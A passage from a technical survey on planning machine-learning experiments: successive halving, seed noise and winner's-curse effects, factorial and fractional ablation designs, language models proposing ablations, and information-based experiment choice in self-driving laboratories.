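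The forecast needs complete curves to learn from, which also take compute. In *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues at Google (2025) replayed thousands of searches on models that predict clicks on advertisements. Their forecasting method first had to train 8 to 64 of the 256 candidates to the end. Ordinary successive halving did better with the same compute by keeping more finalists, and with at least 32 finalists it found the best candidate in all 100 trials. Lin and colleagues suggest that curves from past runs could remove the forecasting method's disadvantage.

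Data from similar past runs seems to help predict how a run will continue. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave language models the first 20% of 682 real training runs, with their settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. On 125 of these questions, adding the curves of three similar past runs cut the prediction error of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 39%.

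They then replayed ten groups of pretraining runs from two open projects, Marin and DCLM. Continuing only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol expected to win gave, on average, a final loss very close to the best in the group. Matching that result by keeping the current leaders required continuing a quarter of the Marin runs or half of the DCLM runs. Using the forecasts took 33.5% less compute on Marin and 42.6% less on DCLM. Ten groups is a small sample, and each test involved a single decision at the 20% mark. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the forecasts did no better than keeping the current leaders.

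A forecast can also favor the wrong run. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes fitting curves to the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model after 120 billion tokens and extending them to 200 billion. The predictions were accurate at three learning rates and poor at the fourth, which was far too low. The loss in that run had not begun to level off, so the fitted curve kept falling steeply and made a bad setting look promising.

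A method that looks only at the learning curve cannot account for a change that has not yet taken effect. Zhao and colleagues trained small models with and without a code change that started after 20% of training. Picking the model that was ahead at the 20% point was correct in only 46% of 36 pairs. Two language models that read a description of the change ranked all 36 pairs correctly.

### Seed noise and lucky winners

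Even if the curves never cross, a ranking is only useful when the candidates differ by more than the seed noise. To separate two candidates by two standard errors, a team needs about

$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and *d* is the true difference in loss. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) reports a σ of at most 0.006 for 125-million-parameter models and gaps of 0.018 or more between the main optimizers it compares. One run of each is enough for that. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives a σ of 0.008 for a 300-million-parameter model trained on little text. At that noise level, detecting a difference of 0.005 would take 21 runs of each candidate.

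Small improvements are often in this second range. On one benchmark in which AI agents try to speed up training, *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found that the loss varied more between reruns of the same configuration than it did after most configuration changes. Benchmark accuracy can be noisier than loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on most benchmarks varied greatly between seeds, even for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. For coding agents, *SERA* (2026) finds that many published gains of 1% to 3% fall within one standard deviation of the noise, and recommends at least three seeds. Yet *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that researchers rarely repeat runs with independent seeds when comparing pretraining methods on models with a few billion parameters.

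Picking the best of many noisy results makes the problem worse, because the winner is usually both good and lucky. If *K* candidates are equally good and their scores vary only by seed noise, the best one will appear better than the average by

$$\sigma\,\kappa_K, \qquad \kappa_K = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_K)\big]$$

where the *Z*s are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The table uses a seed noise of 0.008.

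| Equally good candidates | κ | Apparent improvement in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.008 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.014 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.026 |

So the best of 27 useless filters would seem to lower the loss by about 0.016. At a loss of 3.3 and a scaling exponent of 0.05, that would look like a 10% saving in compute.

When the candidates do differ, part of the winner's lead over the average is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) shows that the real share is *s*²/(*s*² + σ²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality. If true quality varies as much as the noise, half of the lead is real. The top scorer is still the best bet among the 27, provided all had the same number of runs, but it is risky to claim its whole apparent gain or to replace a working recipe with it.

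Rerunning the winner with a new seed gives an unbiased estimate of its performance, because the new run's luck did not affect the choice. Successive halving does this automatically if it restarts every run with a new seed each round. For its 27 extra units of compute, restarting gives an unbiased final score, whereas a resumed run's score still reflects some of its early luck.

Confirming only the doubtful wins takes less compute. *AutoScientists* (2026), a system of cooperating research agents, immediately accepts a change that beats the current best by more than two standard deviations. A smaller gain needs a second run that also beats the current best. This rule is fairly lenient, since a useless change would still pass about 26% of the time if the current best's score were exactly right.

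Confirming every apparent improvement does not always help. Hu and Tang studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small test. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 test questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Choosing a rewrite on half the questions and confirming it on the other half did not lead to better instructions over whole runs. This may be because splitting the test makes both steps noisier, or because a current best that scored high by luck is already hard to beat.

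### Trying new candidates or confirming old ones

Every confirmation run uses compute that could have tested something new. Suppose a team has enough compute for 60 equal runs, and the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of one point. The table gives the expected true quality of the candidate with the best average score, in points above the mean true quality of all candidates.

| How the team uses 60 runs | Noise of 0.5 points | Noise of 1 point | Noise of 3 points |
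|---|---|---|---|
| 60 candidates, one run each | 2.07 | 1.64 | 0.73 |
| 30 candidates, two runs each | 1.93 | 1.67 | 0.87 |
| 12 candidates, five runs each | 1.59 | 1.49 | 0.97 |

If the noise is half as large as the differences between candidates, the team should try as many candidates as it can, once each. If the noise is three times as large as the differences, it is better to try fewer candidates and run each five times. Between those noise levels, the split hardly matters. The team can usually do better than any of these fixed splits by running many candidates once and repeating only the leaders.

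Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, saw the same dependence on noise in simulated protein experiments with 60 measurements. They split the final pick's shortfall into an exploration loss, from never measuring the better candidates, and a selection loss, from picking the wrong one among those measured. On an artificial set of candidates, their two rules without inside information used 24% and 38% of their measurements to repeat earlier ones. On two sets of real protein data, the best simple rule repeated at most 1%, although repeating helped there too when the noise was greater. The right share of the budget for confirmation varies, and a team has to measure its own seed noise before choosing one.

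### More processors or more rounds

Extra processors let a team run more candidates at once, but the team still has to wait for each round's results before choosing which candidates to continue. In the 27-candidate example, resumed runs take at least as long as one full run, however many processors the team has. If each run needs one processor, the first round uses 27 processors and the last uses only one.

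*A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) presents ASHA, an algorithm that keeps processors busy. ASHA promotes a candidate as soon as its result ranks in the top third so far, and starts a new candidate whenever there are none to promote. It wrongly promotes roughly √*n* of the *n* candidates in the first round, so the share of mistakes shrinks as the search grows. It still picks new candidates at random.

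When each trial in a search depends on the results of earlier ones, the trials have to run one after another. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), a language model proposed each new set of hyperparameters based on the results of all earlier trials. Each search ran at most 30 trials and stopped early after five in a row without a meaningful improvement. If each trial took a day, a search could take a month, and extra processors would help only by shortening trials or running separate searches.

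Suppose each idea changes a model's score by a random amount that averages zero, with a standard deviation of one point, and that tests measure the change exactly. The best of 27 ideas gains about 2.0 points. Ten times the processors could test 270 ideas in the same time, and the best of those gains about 2.8. But testing 27 ideas and then 27 more that build on the winner gains about 4.0 in total, with a fifth as many experiments as testing 270. Even if the second round's ideas were a full point worse on average, the total would be about 3.0. This assumes that gains add up, which they may not. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first improved on the previous version.

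A team can fit more rounds of experiments into the same time by putting more processors on each run. With 27 processors and tests that each take 27 processor-days, it could run 27 tests side by side for 27 days, or give every processor to one test at a time and finish one a day. Ignoring overhead, both schedules complete 27 tests in 27 days, but in the second each test can build on all the earlier ones. However, processors sharing a run spend part of their time exchanging data, so one large run wastes more compute than many small ones. Running fewer tests at once therefore helps only while what the team learns between tests is worth more than the wasted compute.

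The case for more rounds is weaker if a few ideas are far better than the rest. If the value of ideas followed a power law with an exponent of 2, testing ten times as many ideas would make the best one about three times as good, and 270 parallel tests would beat two rounds of 27.

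## Planning ablation studies with factorial and fractional designs

Successive halving finds the best of several rival versions of one change. A training recipe combines many different changes, and researchers use ablations to find out which ones to keep. These experiments remove or alter components of a system to learn what each contributes. Peer reviewers expect them. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) found that nearly half of submissions from 2023 to 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, received at least one review that mentioned ablations.

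The usual ablation study removes one component at a time from the complete system. Testing ten components this way takes only eleven runs, but the results can be misleading when the components affect one another.

### What removing one component at a time misses

Suppose a recipe includes the duplicate filter and a second filter that deletes low-quality pages. Many near-copies are also low-quality pages, so either filter removes most of the bad text. The table gives the loss for all four combinations. (The numbers are invented.)

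| | Without quality filter | With quality filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without duplicate filter | 3.30 | 3.24 |
| With duplicate filter | 3.24 | 3.23 |

Removing both filters from the complete recipe raises the loss by 0.07, but removing either one alone raises it by only 0.01. A team that tested only single removals might conclude that neither filter matters and drop both.

Suppose the two changes are a higher learning rate and an extra normalization layer, and each helps only when the other is present.

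| | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning rate | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| Higher learning rate | 3.30 | 3.24 |

Removing either the learning rate change or the normalization raises the loss by 0.06, so each looks responsible for the pair's whole gain. Adding changes one at a time to a bare baseline leads to the opposite mistakes. Each filter appears to lower the loss by 0.06, although together they lower it by only 0.07, and the learning rate change and the normalization each appear to have no effect.

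With all four results, a researcher can separate what each component does on average from how much it depends on the other. Write *L*<sub>ab</sub> for the loss, where *a* and *b* are 1 if components A and B are present and 0 if not:

$$\text{main effect of A} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(L_{11} - L_{01}) + (L_{10} - L_{00})\big]$$

$$\text{interaction of A and B} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(L_{11} - L_{01}) - (L_{10} - L_{00})\big]$$

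The main effect of A is the average change in loss from adding A, with and without B. The interaction is half the difference between the change with B and the change without B. Each filter has a main effect of −0.035, and their interaction is +0.025. The main effect plus the interaction gives the effect of one filter when the other is present, −0.01, and the main effect minus the interaction gives its effect when the other is absent, −0.06. For the learning rate and the normalization, the main effects and the interaction are all −0.03. Some studies, such as *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, leave out the factor of one half, so readers have to check which definition a paper uses before comparing numbers.

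In practice, combined changes can yield more or less than their separate gains predict. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) uses data from the Swedish bearing manufacturer SKF, whose engineers tested a new heat treatment and a new ring shape. Their standard bearing lasted 17 hours. The heat treatment alone raised that to 26 hours and the ring shape alone to 25, but the two together raised it to 85. In language models, the gains more often overlap. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from a set of published improvements and predicted a 21.7-fold saving in compute over their LSTM baseline, but combining the improvements saved only 7.9-fold.

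Researchers can detect interactions with few runs by removing each component from the complete system and also testing each one alone. *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) describes this plan for six kinds of background information that a language model could use to propose theorems. It needed 13 conditions instead of the 64 required to test every combination. In the filter example, this plan would show that each filter adds 0.06 alone and 0.01 when the other is present. With six components, though, it would not show which of the others a component overlaps with.

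The ablation that takes the least compute is removing a component from a trained model. As *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) points out, this measures how much the trained model relies on the component. A model trained without it from the start might have learned to do just as well, so the method can greatly overstate what a component contributes.

### Testing every combination

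The statistician Ronald Fisher developed the full factorial design, which tests every combination of components. With *k* components that are each present or absent, this design takes 2<sup>*k*</sup> runs.

A full factorial design reveals every interaction and uses its runs efficiently. With three components and eight runs, four runs contain component A and four don't, and B and C are present equally often in both groups. The main effect of A is therefore the difference between the two groups' averages. If seed noise gives each run a variance of σ², the estimated effect has variance σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2. The same eight runs give equally precise estimates for B and C. The software company Stat-Ease explains that a researcher who changes one component at a time has to run the baseline and each variant four times, or 16 runs in total, to match this precision.

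The number of combinations grows quickly, however. Four components take 16 runs and ten take 1,024.

### Half the combinations for four components

In 1945 the statistician David Finney introduced fractional designs, which test a balanced selection of the combinations. For four components, a standard design runs eight of the 16 combinations. The researcher lists all eight combinations of A, B and C, with +1 for present and −1 for absent, and sets D to the product of the three signs, written D = ABC.

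In the following example, A is the duplicate filter, B is the quality filter, C is a new optimizer and D is an extra normalization layer. The losses are invented and contain no seed noise, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The two filters still overlap, C always lowers the loss by 0.05, and D always lowers it by 0.02.

| Run | A | B | C | D = ABC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3.30 |
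| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 3.22 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 3.22 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 3.23 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 3.23 |
| 6 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 3.19 |
| 7 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 3.19 |
| 8 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3.16 |

The runs with A (2, 4, 6 and 8) average 3.200 and those without it average 3.235, so the main effect of A is −0.035, the same value that all 16 combinations would give. To estimate the interaction of A and B, the researcher multiplies their columns and compares the runs where the product is +1 (1, 4, 5 and 8) with the rest, which gives +0.025.

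Halving the runs makes the product of C and D +1 in exactly the same four runs as the product of A and B. The +0.025 is therefore the sum of the AB and CD interactions, and the eight runs can't separate them. Statisticians call such effects aliases. Multiplying both sides of D = ABC by D gives I = ABCD, where I is a column of +1s, because any letter multiplied by itself cancels. Multiplying I = ABCD by any effect then gives that effect's alias.

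| Estimate from the eight runs | What it measures |
|---|---|
| −0.035 | A + BCD |
| −0.035 | B + ACD |
| −0.050 | C + ABD |
| −0.020 | D + ABC |
| +0.025 | AB + CD |
| 0 | AC + BD |
| 0 | AD + BC |

The team can usually ignore the three-way interactions, which tend to be small, but it can't ignore the ambiguity between AB and CD, because the same eight results fit both explanations and each supports a different decision. If the filters overlap, dropping one of them lowers the score by only 0.01. If the optimizer and the normalization layer overlap, dropping a filter lowers the score by 0.035, and the normalization layer adds nothing useful once the optimizer is there.

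A design's resolution is the length of its shortest word equal to I, written in Roman numerals. The eight-run design has resolution IV because its only word, ABCD, has four letters. According to *Blocking of full factorial designs*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the American standards agency, main effects in a resolution III design are aliased with two-way interactions. At resolution IV, main effects are not aliased with two-way interactions, but two-way interactions are aliased with each other. At resolution V, two-way interactions are aliased only with three-way or higher interactions. The table shows the best resolution available for a given number of runs.

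| Components | 8 runs | 16 runs | 32 runs | 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | IV | All combinations | | |
| 5 | III | V | All combinations | |
| 6 | III | IV | VI | All combinations |
| 8 | | IV | IV | V |
| 11 | | III | IV | IV |

The half-fraction estimates each of its four main effects with a variance of σ²/2. Changing one component at a time takes 20 runs to match that variance, four for the baseline and four for each variant. Running the baseline six times and each variant three times gives the same variance in 18 runs.

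This advantage applies only to average effects. Suppose the team wants to know what A contributes to the complete recipe and suspects that A interacts with the other three components. The estimate is then the sum of A's main effect and three interactions. Each of these four terms has a variance of σ²/2, so the sum has a variance of 2σ², the same as a single pair of runs with and without A. A factorial design is therefore more efficient mainly when most interactions are small, though it also lets the team check whether they are.

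### Screening many components and following up

When a laboratory has many components to test and expects only a few to matter, it can start with a resolution III design. In 1946 Plackett and Burman published designs that test up to 11 components in 12 runs, or 19 in 20. Changing 11 components one at a time also takes 12 runs, but each effect is then estimated from only two runs and has a variance of 2σ², where σ² is the variance of a single run. In the Plackett-Burman design, each effect compares two averages of six runs and has a variance of σ²/3, one-sixth as large. NIST warns that main effects in these designs are heavily confounded with two-way interactions, so a component can look important because two others interact.

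Rocke describes a cyclist who tested seven features of a bicycle ride in eight climbs of the same hill. Times for repeated climbs had a standard deviation of about three seconds, which gives each estimated effect a standard deviation of about 2.1 seconds. The gear changed the climbing time by 22.5 seconds and the dynamo by 12. The third-largest effect, 3.5 seconds for seat height, is aliased with the interaction between gear and dynamo, so the seat may not have caused it.

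After screening, a few more runs can resolve the ambiguities that matter. In the four-component example, the team could run the other eight combinations, in which D is minus the product of A, B and C. The product of C and D has the opposite sign from the product of A and B in these runs, so the second half measures AB − CD, while the first measured AB + CD. Half the sum of the two estimates is AB, and half the difference is CD.

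One extra run, with A, C and D present and B absent, can also help. Its loss should be 3.170 if the filters overlap and 3.195 if the optimizer and normalization overlap. With seed noise of 0.008, this run would usually identify the right explanation, though a second would be prudent.

### Seeds as blocks, and how many to run

Researchers can also remove some of the noise from their estimates by running the whole design on each seed. If one seed happens to give the model harder text, every loss from that seed is higher, but the increase affects as many runs with A as without it and cancels out. A team that ran all the configurations with A on one seed and all those without it on another would mistake the increase for an effect of A. Statisticians call a group of runs that share conditions such as the seed a block.

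A block can also contain part of a design. To split a full factorial for three components across two clusters of processors, NIST's method is to run the four combinations whose signs multiply to −1 on one cluster and the other four on the second. The difference between the clusters is then aliased with the three-way interaction, but not with the main effects or two-way interactions. A team with enough compute for 16 runs on four components can split the 16 combinations by the same rule, running one half on the first seed and the other half on the second. This estimates the main effects as precisely as repeating the first half on the second seed would, and it also separates the AB interaction from CD.

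The formula for comparing two candidates, *n* = 8σ²/*d*² runs of each, also gives the size of a factorial design. Here *d* is the main effect and *n* counts the runs with a component present, so the total is

$$N = \frac{16\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

for all the components together. The table rounds this up to whole repeats of the eight-run design. The first noise level is one measured in a model with about 50 million active parameters, and the second is the 0.008 used in earlier examples.

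| Main effect on loss | Total runs, seed noise 0.0036 | Total runs, seed noise 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.005 | 16 | 48 |
| 0.002 | 56 | 256 |

With these numbers, the true effect equals two standard errors, so noise will push the estimate below that threshold about half the time. To detect the effect four times out of five, the team needs about twice as many runs. Detecting an interaction, where one component changes another's benefit by some amount, takes four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of that size.

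*Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* explains that a factorial trial of seven therapy components needed 632 participants to detect a small effect of any of them. Seven separate trials of that size would have needed about 4,400. The researchers also accepted a 10% chance of a false positive, instead of the usual 5%, to reduce the risk of discarding a component that works. Laboratories face the same trade-off. If a useless component adds only a little code, keeping it by mistake usually does less harm than dropping one that would have saved compute in every later run.

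### Factorial designs on language models

In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five published changes to small language models with a resolution V half-fraction. Sengupta ran each of the 16 configurations on two seeds, for 32 runs excluding preliminary tuning. Runs with the same seed used identical batches of text. Changing one component at a time would take 96 runs to reach the same precision.

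| Change | Average effect on loss |
|---|---|
| Mixture of experts (each token uses only a few of many small sub-networks) | −0.098 |
| Muon optimizer | −0.051 |
| Hybrid (recurrent layers replace six of the eight attention layers) | −0.037 |
| Extra normalization | −0.019 |
| Gate on the output of attention | +0.002 |

The two seeds gave estimates within 0.004 of each other for all five factors. The gains were mostly additive, but six of the ten two-way interactions were larger than noise could easily explain. The largest was between Muon and the hybrid. If three-way interactions are negligible, the hybrid lowered the loss by about 0.049 without Muon and by only 0.024 with it. A paper that tested the hybrid against an AdamW baseline would therefore report about twice the gain that a lab already using Muon would get.

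The gate's effect depends on the baseline. Adding it to a model with none of the other changes lowered the loss by 0.019, but its average effect across the design was close to zero. These runs aren't enough to decide whether the gate belongs in the final recipe, because the half-fraction left out the configuration with the other four changes and no gate. Based on its average effect and estimated interactions, the gate is predicted to raise the loss by about 0.003 in the complete recipe, with a standard error of about the same size.

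Even that prediction may be too confident. By the same estimates, the gate alone should raise the baseline's loss by about 0.001, but it lowered the loss by 0.019. That is a gap of about 0.020, and seed noise would typically account for only about 0.005. So some of the higher-order interactions that the design assumes away are probably real, and the team would have to train the missing configuration to be sure.

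Repeating the runs on a second seed also corrected an overestimate of the seed noise. With one seed, the 16 results are just enough to estimate the 16 unknowns, so they can't also be used to measure noise directly. Sengupta first used the standard workaround of assuming that most effects are zero and inferring the noise from the spread of the estimates. Because most of the effects were real, this gave a seed noise of about 0.020, nearly six times the 0.0036 measured from the repeated runs. At the higher figure, the benefit of normalization and all the interactions would have looked like noise.

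Sengupta warns that the findings may not hold for larger models. Adding experts also tripled the model's total parameters, though not the number active for each token, so part of the gain may come from extra capacity. The study used the same validation text for preliminary tuning and the final comparison.

Factorial studies of systems built around language models have also found some overlapping gains. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) reports results for all 16 combinations of four features in a system that looks up documents before it answers. Checking the answer after writing it raised the quality score by 0.51 without one of the retrieval features and by 0.27 with it. The paper treats this overlap as suggestive because its confidence interval nearly reached zero. Otherwise, the gains were close to additive.

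*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used the D = ABC design to test four aids for an AI agent that writes input files for physics simulators. The clearest result was that searching the simulator's documentation lowered the score by 0.037 on average. The researchers then ran the combination of the other three aids, which the half-fraction had left out. It scored 0.911, against 0.921 for the best combination already tested, a difference within the noise.

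### Measuring the importance of hyperparameters

A laboratory that has already tuned its hyperparameters has hundreds of results that no one planned as a factorial design. In *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance* (2014), Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown showed how to analyze them in a similar way. They fit a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict the score of any combination of settings. They then split the variance of the predicted scores across the whole range of settings into parts:

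$$V = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \dots$$

Here *V*<sub>i</sub> is the variance due to hyperparameter *i* alone, and *V*<sub>ij</sub> is the variance due to the interaction of *i* and *j*. The importance of a hyperparameter is its share of the total variance. Hutter and his co-authors found that a few hyperparameters accounted for most of the variance, even when there were very many to tune.

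In a balanced two-level design, each effect's share of the variance between configurations is proportional to its square. In Sengupta's results, the experts account for about 67% of this variance, Muon for 18%, the hybrid for 9%, normalization for 3%, and all ten interactions together for 4%. One of those interactions halves the value of the hybrid, so a small share of the variance is no reason to ignore an interaction when deciding what to include.

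The shares also depend on the range of values tested. If the learning rate range includes values at which training collapses, the learning rate will look overwhelmingly important, even if every sensible value works equally well. The random forest is also less reliable in regions that a tuning algorithm avoided, because it has little data there.

### When a formal design is a poor choice

Compute is the most common obstacle. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that a single run of its puzzle-solving system cost about $2,400, so its developers analyzed one run after the fact, which they acknowledged could not reveal interactions. An eight-run half-fraction would have cost about $19,000. Larger plans can be hard to finish. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) selected 242 configurations by computer but completed only 167 because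 of rate limits on a commercial model and repeated database resets. The completed runs were still enough to estimate the main effects and 28 two-way interactions, though they covered only three of the four levels of one component.

Failed runs do more damage in a small factorial design than in a one-at-a-time study, because every run counts toward every effect. Suppose a run that should have scored 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 fails. Recording it as zero shifts all four main effects in the eight-run design by 0.225. Leaving it out still allows the main effects to be estimated, but removes the balance that made them easy to separate. A bug in one component also affects more runs. During development, Sengupta found that the component that assigns tokens to experts could produce invalid gradients. Half of the 16 configurations included the experts, but only one would have in a study that added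 changes to a baseline one at a time.

Two-level designs also work poorly when a component has many versions. The duplicate filter has 27 possible thresholds, and testing only the lowest and highest would miss the best value if it lies in between. Four such components would have more than 500,000 combinations.

A deeper objection to factorial designs is that a laboratory often wants only the best recipe, not an estimate of each component's effect. *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (2026), which concerns tests on online platforms, argues that classical factorial designs are aimed at the wrong goal in such cases. It proposes eliminating the weak levels of each factor in a first stage. Successive halving also drops weak candidates early, which saves compute that a factorial design would use on configurations unlikely to win. Half of Sengupta's configurations, for example,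 lacked the experts, by far the most valuable change, and so had little chance of winning.

Changing one component at a time can also work well if the researcher keeps each improvement before testing the next. In the four-component example, adding A, B, C and D in turn lowers the loss from 3.30 to 3.24, 3.23, 3.18 and 3.16, and the team reaches the complete recipe in five runs instead of eight. At SKF, an engineer who kept the heat treatment and then tried the new ring shape would have found the 85-hour bearing on the third test. The statistician Cuthbert Daniel considered one-at-a-time experiments economical when the noise is small compared with the expected effects, but warned that two-way interactions can bias their results.

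The approach fails with the learning rate and normalization because neither change helps alone, so the researcher would reject both. It is also unreliable for small effects, such as the second filter's gain of 0.01, which is barely larger than the seed noise of 0.008. So it suits low-compute searches for a good recipe when the effects are large. A factorial design is more useful when the results will inform several later recipes, or when a component slows the final model and the laboratory needs to know whether it can drop that component. If the team would keep every component that doesn't hurt, most of the information from either kind of study wouldn't affect its decisions.

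### AI systems that plan ablations

Coding agents make it easier to implement and check many combinations, but someone still has to choose which components to vary. Abramovich and Chechik tested whether language models can make this choice. In the first task, a model read a machine learning paper up to the end of its method section and proposed five ablations. A panel of three language models compared these with the ablations in the full paper. In the second task, a model read a whole ICLR submission and proposed two missing ablations, which the panel compared with those the reviewers had requested.

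The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, found 45% of the ablations on average across the two tasks. Ten doctoral students in machine learning each tried the first task on one paper. Their F1 score, which combines precision (the share of proposals that matched) and recall (the share of the paper's ablations found), was 0.66, against 0.43 for GPT-5.4. The students' main advantage was precision, which was 1.82 times the model's. A model working through the files as an agent did no better than one given a single prompt.

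The models' mistakes resemble those of a researcher who doesn't know which parts of a method matter. They were much better at proposing removals than sensible replacements, although 59% of the ablations in the papers were modifications. The modifications they proposed often varied a hyperparameter instead of replacing a core component. They also tended to list a fixed number of ablations without putting the most informative first, which is a serious weakness when compute is scarce.

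*AbGen* (2025) is an earlier benchmark in which a model designs an ablation for a component the researchers have already chosen. Experts who reviewed the designs found that some had steps too vague to reproduce, some tested only part of the component, and some had objectives that targeted an unimportant component.

Comparing proposals with papers is imperfect because a good ablation that the original researchers never ran counts as a miss. Such ablations probably do not explain most of the gap, since Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals and found that 58 matched the papers and only seven others were valuable. There were few students, and the panel's judgments agreed only moderately with those of human annotators.

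A bigger limitation for planning experiments under a compute budget is that *AblationBench* scores each ablation separately. A plan that used eight well-chosen runs to find an interaction would score no higher than a list of single removals. The benchmark therefore measures how closely models follow the usual practice, including its failure to test for interactions.

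## Automated experiment choice in self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next physical experiment and robots carry it out, so the plan can change after every result, whereas a factorial design fixes its runs in advance. Chemists and materials scientists have worked this way for less than a decade, but they have often compared the software's choices with random picks, grids and expert judgment.

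### The closed loop

A chemist who wants the highest yield from a reaction can vary its temperature, concentration and solvent. The software in a self-driving laboratory can choose these settings by Bayesian optimization, as in hyperparameter tuning, except that each trial is a reaction run by a robot instead of a training run. The surrogate model is often a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar yields, so its predictions become less certain farther from the settings already tried.

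An acquisition function turns the model's prediction and uncertainty for each candidate setting into a single score. The robot runs the setting with the highest score, the software adds the result to its data and refits the model, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

The scoring rule depends on the chemist's goal. To find out which of two explanations of the reaction is correct, she should choose the most informative experiment. If she only wants a good recipe, she should choose the experiment most likely to produce one.

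### Scoring experiments by information

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a score for experiments that aim at knowledge in 1956. Lindley, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, borrowed the idea of entropy from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and a hypothesis known to be true has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of an experiment *e* is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it:

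$$\text{EIG}(e) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_z\big[H(\theta \mid z)\big], \qquad H(\theta) = -\sum_\theta p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta)$$

Here θ is the unknown and *z* is the result. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) explains that calculating the gain requires prior probabilities for θ and a simulator that gives the probability of each result for each possible θ.

*Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes that this quantity equals the mutual information between the unknown and the result. Mutual information is symmetric, so the formula can be turned around:

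$$\text{EIG}(e) = H(z) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(z \mid \theta)\big]$$

The first term is the researcher's uncertainty about the result. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if she knew which hypothesis was true. This remaining uncertainty comes only from noise. An experiment is therefore informative when the hypotheses predict different results and the noise is small enough for the difference to show. If every hypothesis predicts the same result, the experiment gives zero bits of information, however precise it is.

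Unlike the value of information, this score does not account for whether any decision depends on the answer. Lindley intended it for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world, and *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* describes how it fits into decision theory, with information as the utility.

### Scoring experiments by improvement

A chemist who wants the best recipe can use expected improvement instead. If *f*\* is the best yield so far and the model's prediction for setting *x* is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, then

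$$\text{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(x) - f^*, 0)\big] = s\,\big[\varphi(u) + u\,\Phi(u)\big], \qquad u = \frac{\mu - f^*}{s}$$

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The score rises with the predicted yield and with the uncertainty.

The table compares the two scores for three invented settings when the best yield so far is 80%. The information gain is how much one measurement, with noise of 5 points, would reveal about that setting's own yield.

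| Setting | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Expected improvement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the current best | 82% | 2 points | 2.2 points | 0.11 bits |
| Moderately different | 75% | 10 points | 2.0 points | 1.16 bits |
| Almost unexplored | 40% | 20 points | 0.2 points | 2.04 bits |

Expected improvement scores the setting near the current best slightly higher. Information gain scores the almost unexplored setting higher, although that setting has only about a 2% chance of beating 80%. A laboratory that used information gain to look for a good recipe would therefore run many experiments on settings that are unlikely to provide one.

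### Why choosing one step at a time misleads

Choosing one experiment at a time by expected improvement per unit of cost can waste a budget, as Xie and colleagues explained, and information per unit of cost has the same weakness. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. An accurate test identifies the true one 90% of the time and costs 5 units, and a cheap test identifies it 70% of the time and costs 1. Either result of either test is equally likely beforehand, so *H*(*z*) is 1 bit. The noise in the accurate test has an entropy of

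$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

so the test gives 0.53 bits. The same calculation for the cheap test gives 0.12 bits. Per unit of cost, the cheap test looks slightly better, at 0.12 bits against 0.11.

A laboratory with 5 units to use should still run the accurate test. The table shows the results of repeating tests that use fewer units, if their errors are independent.

| Cheap tests | Total cost | Total information (bits) | Added by the last test (bits) |
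|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
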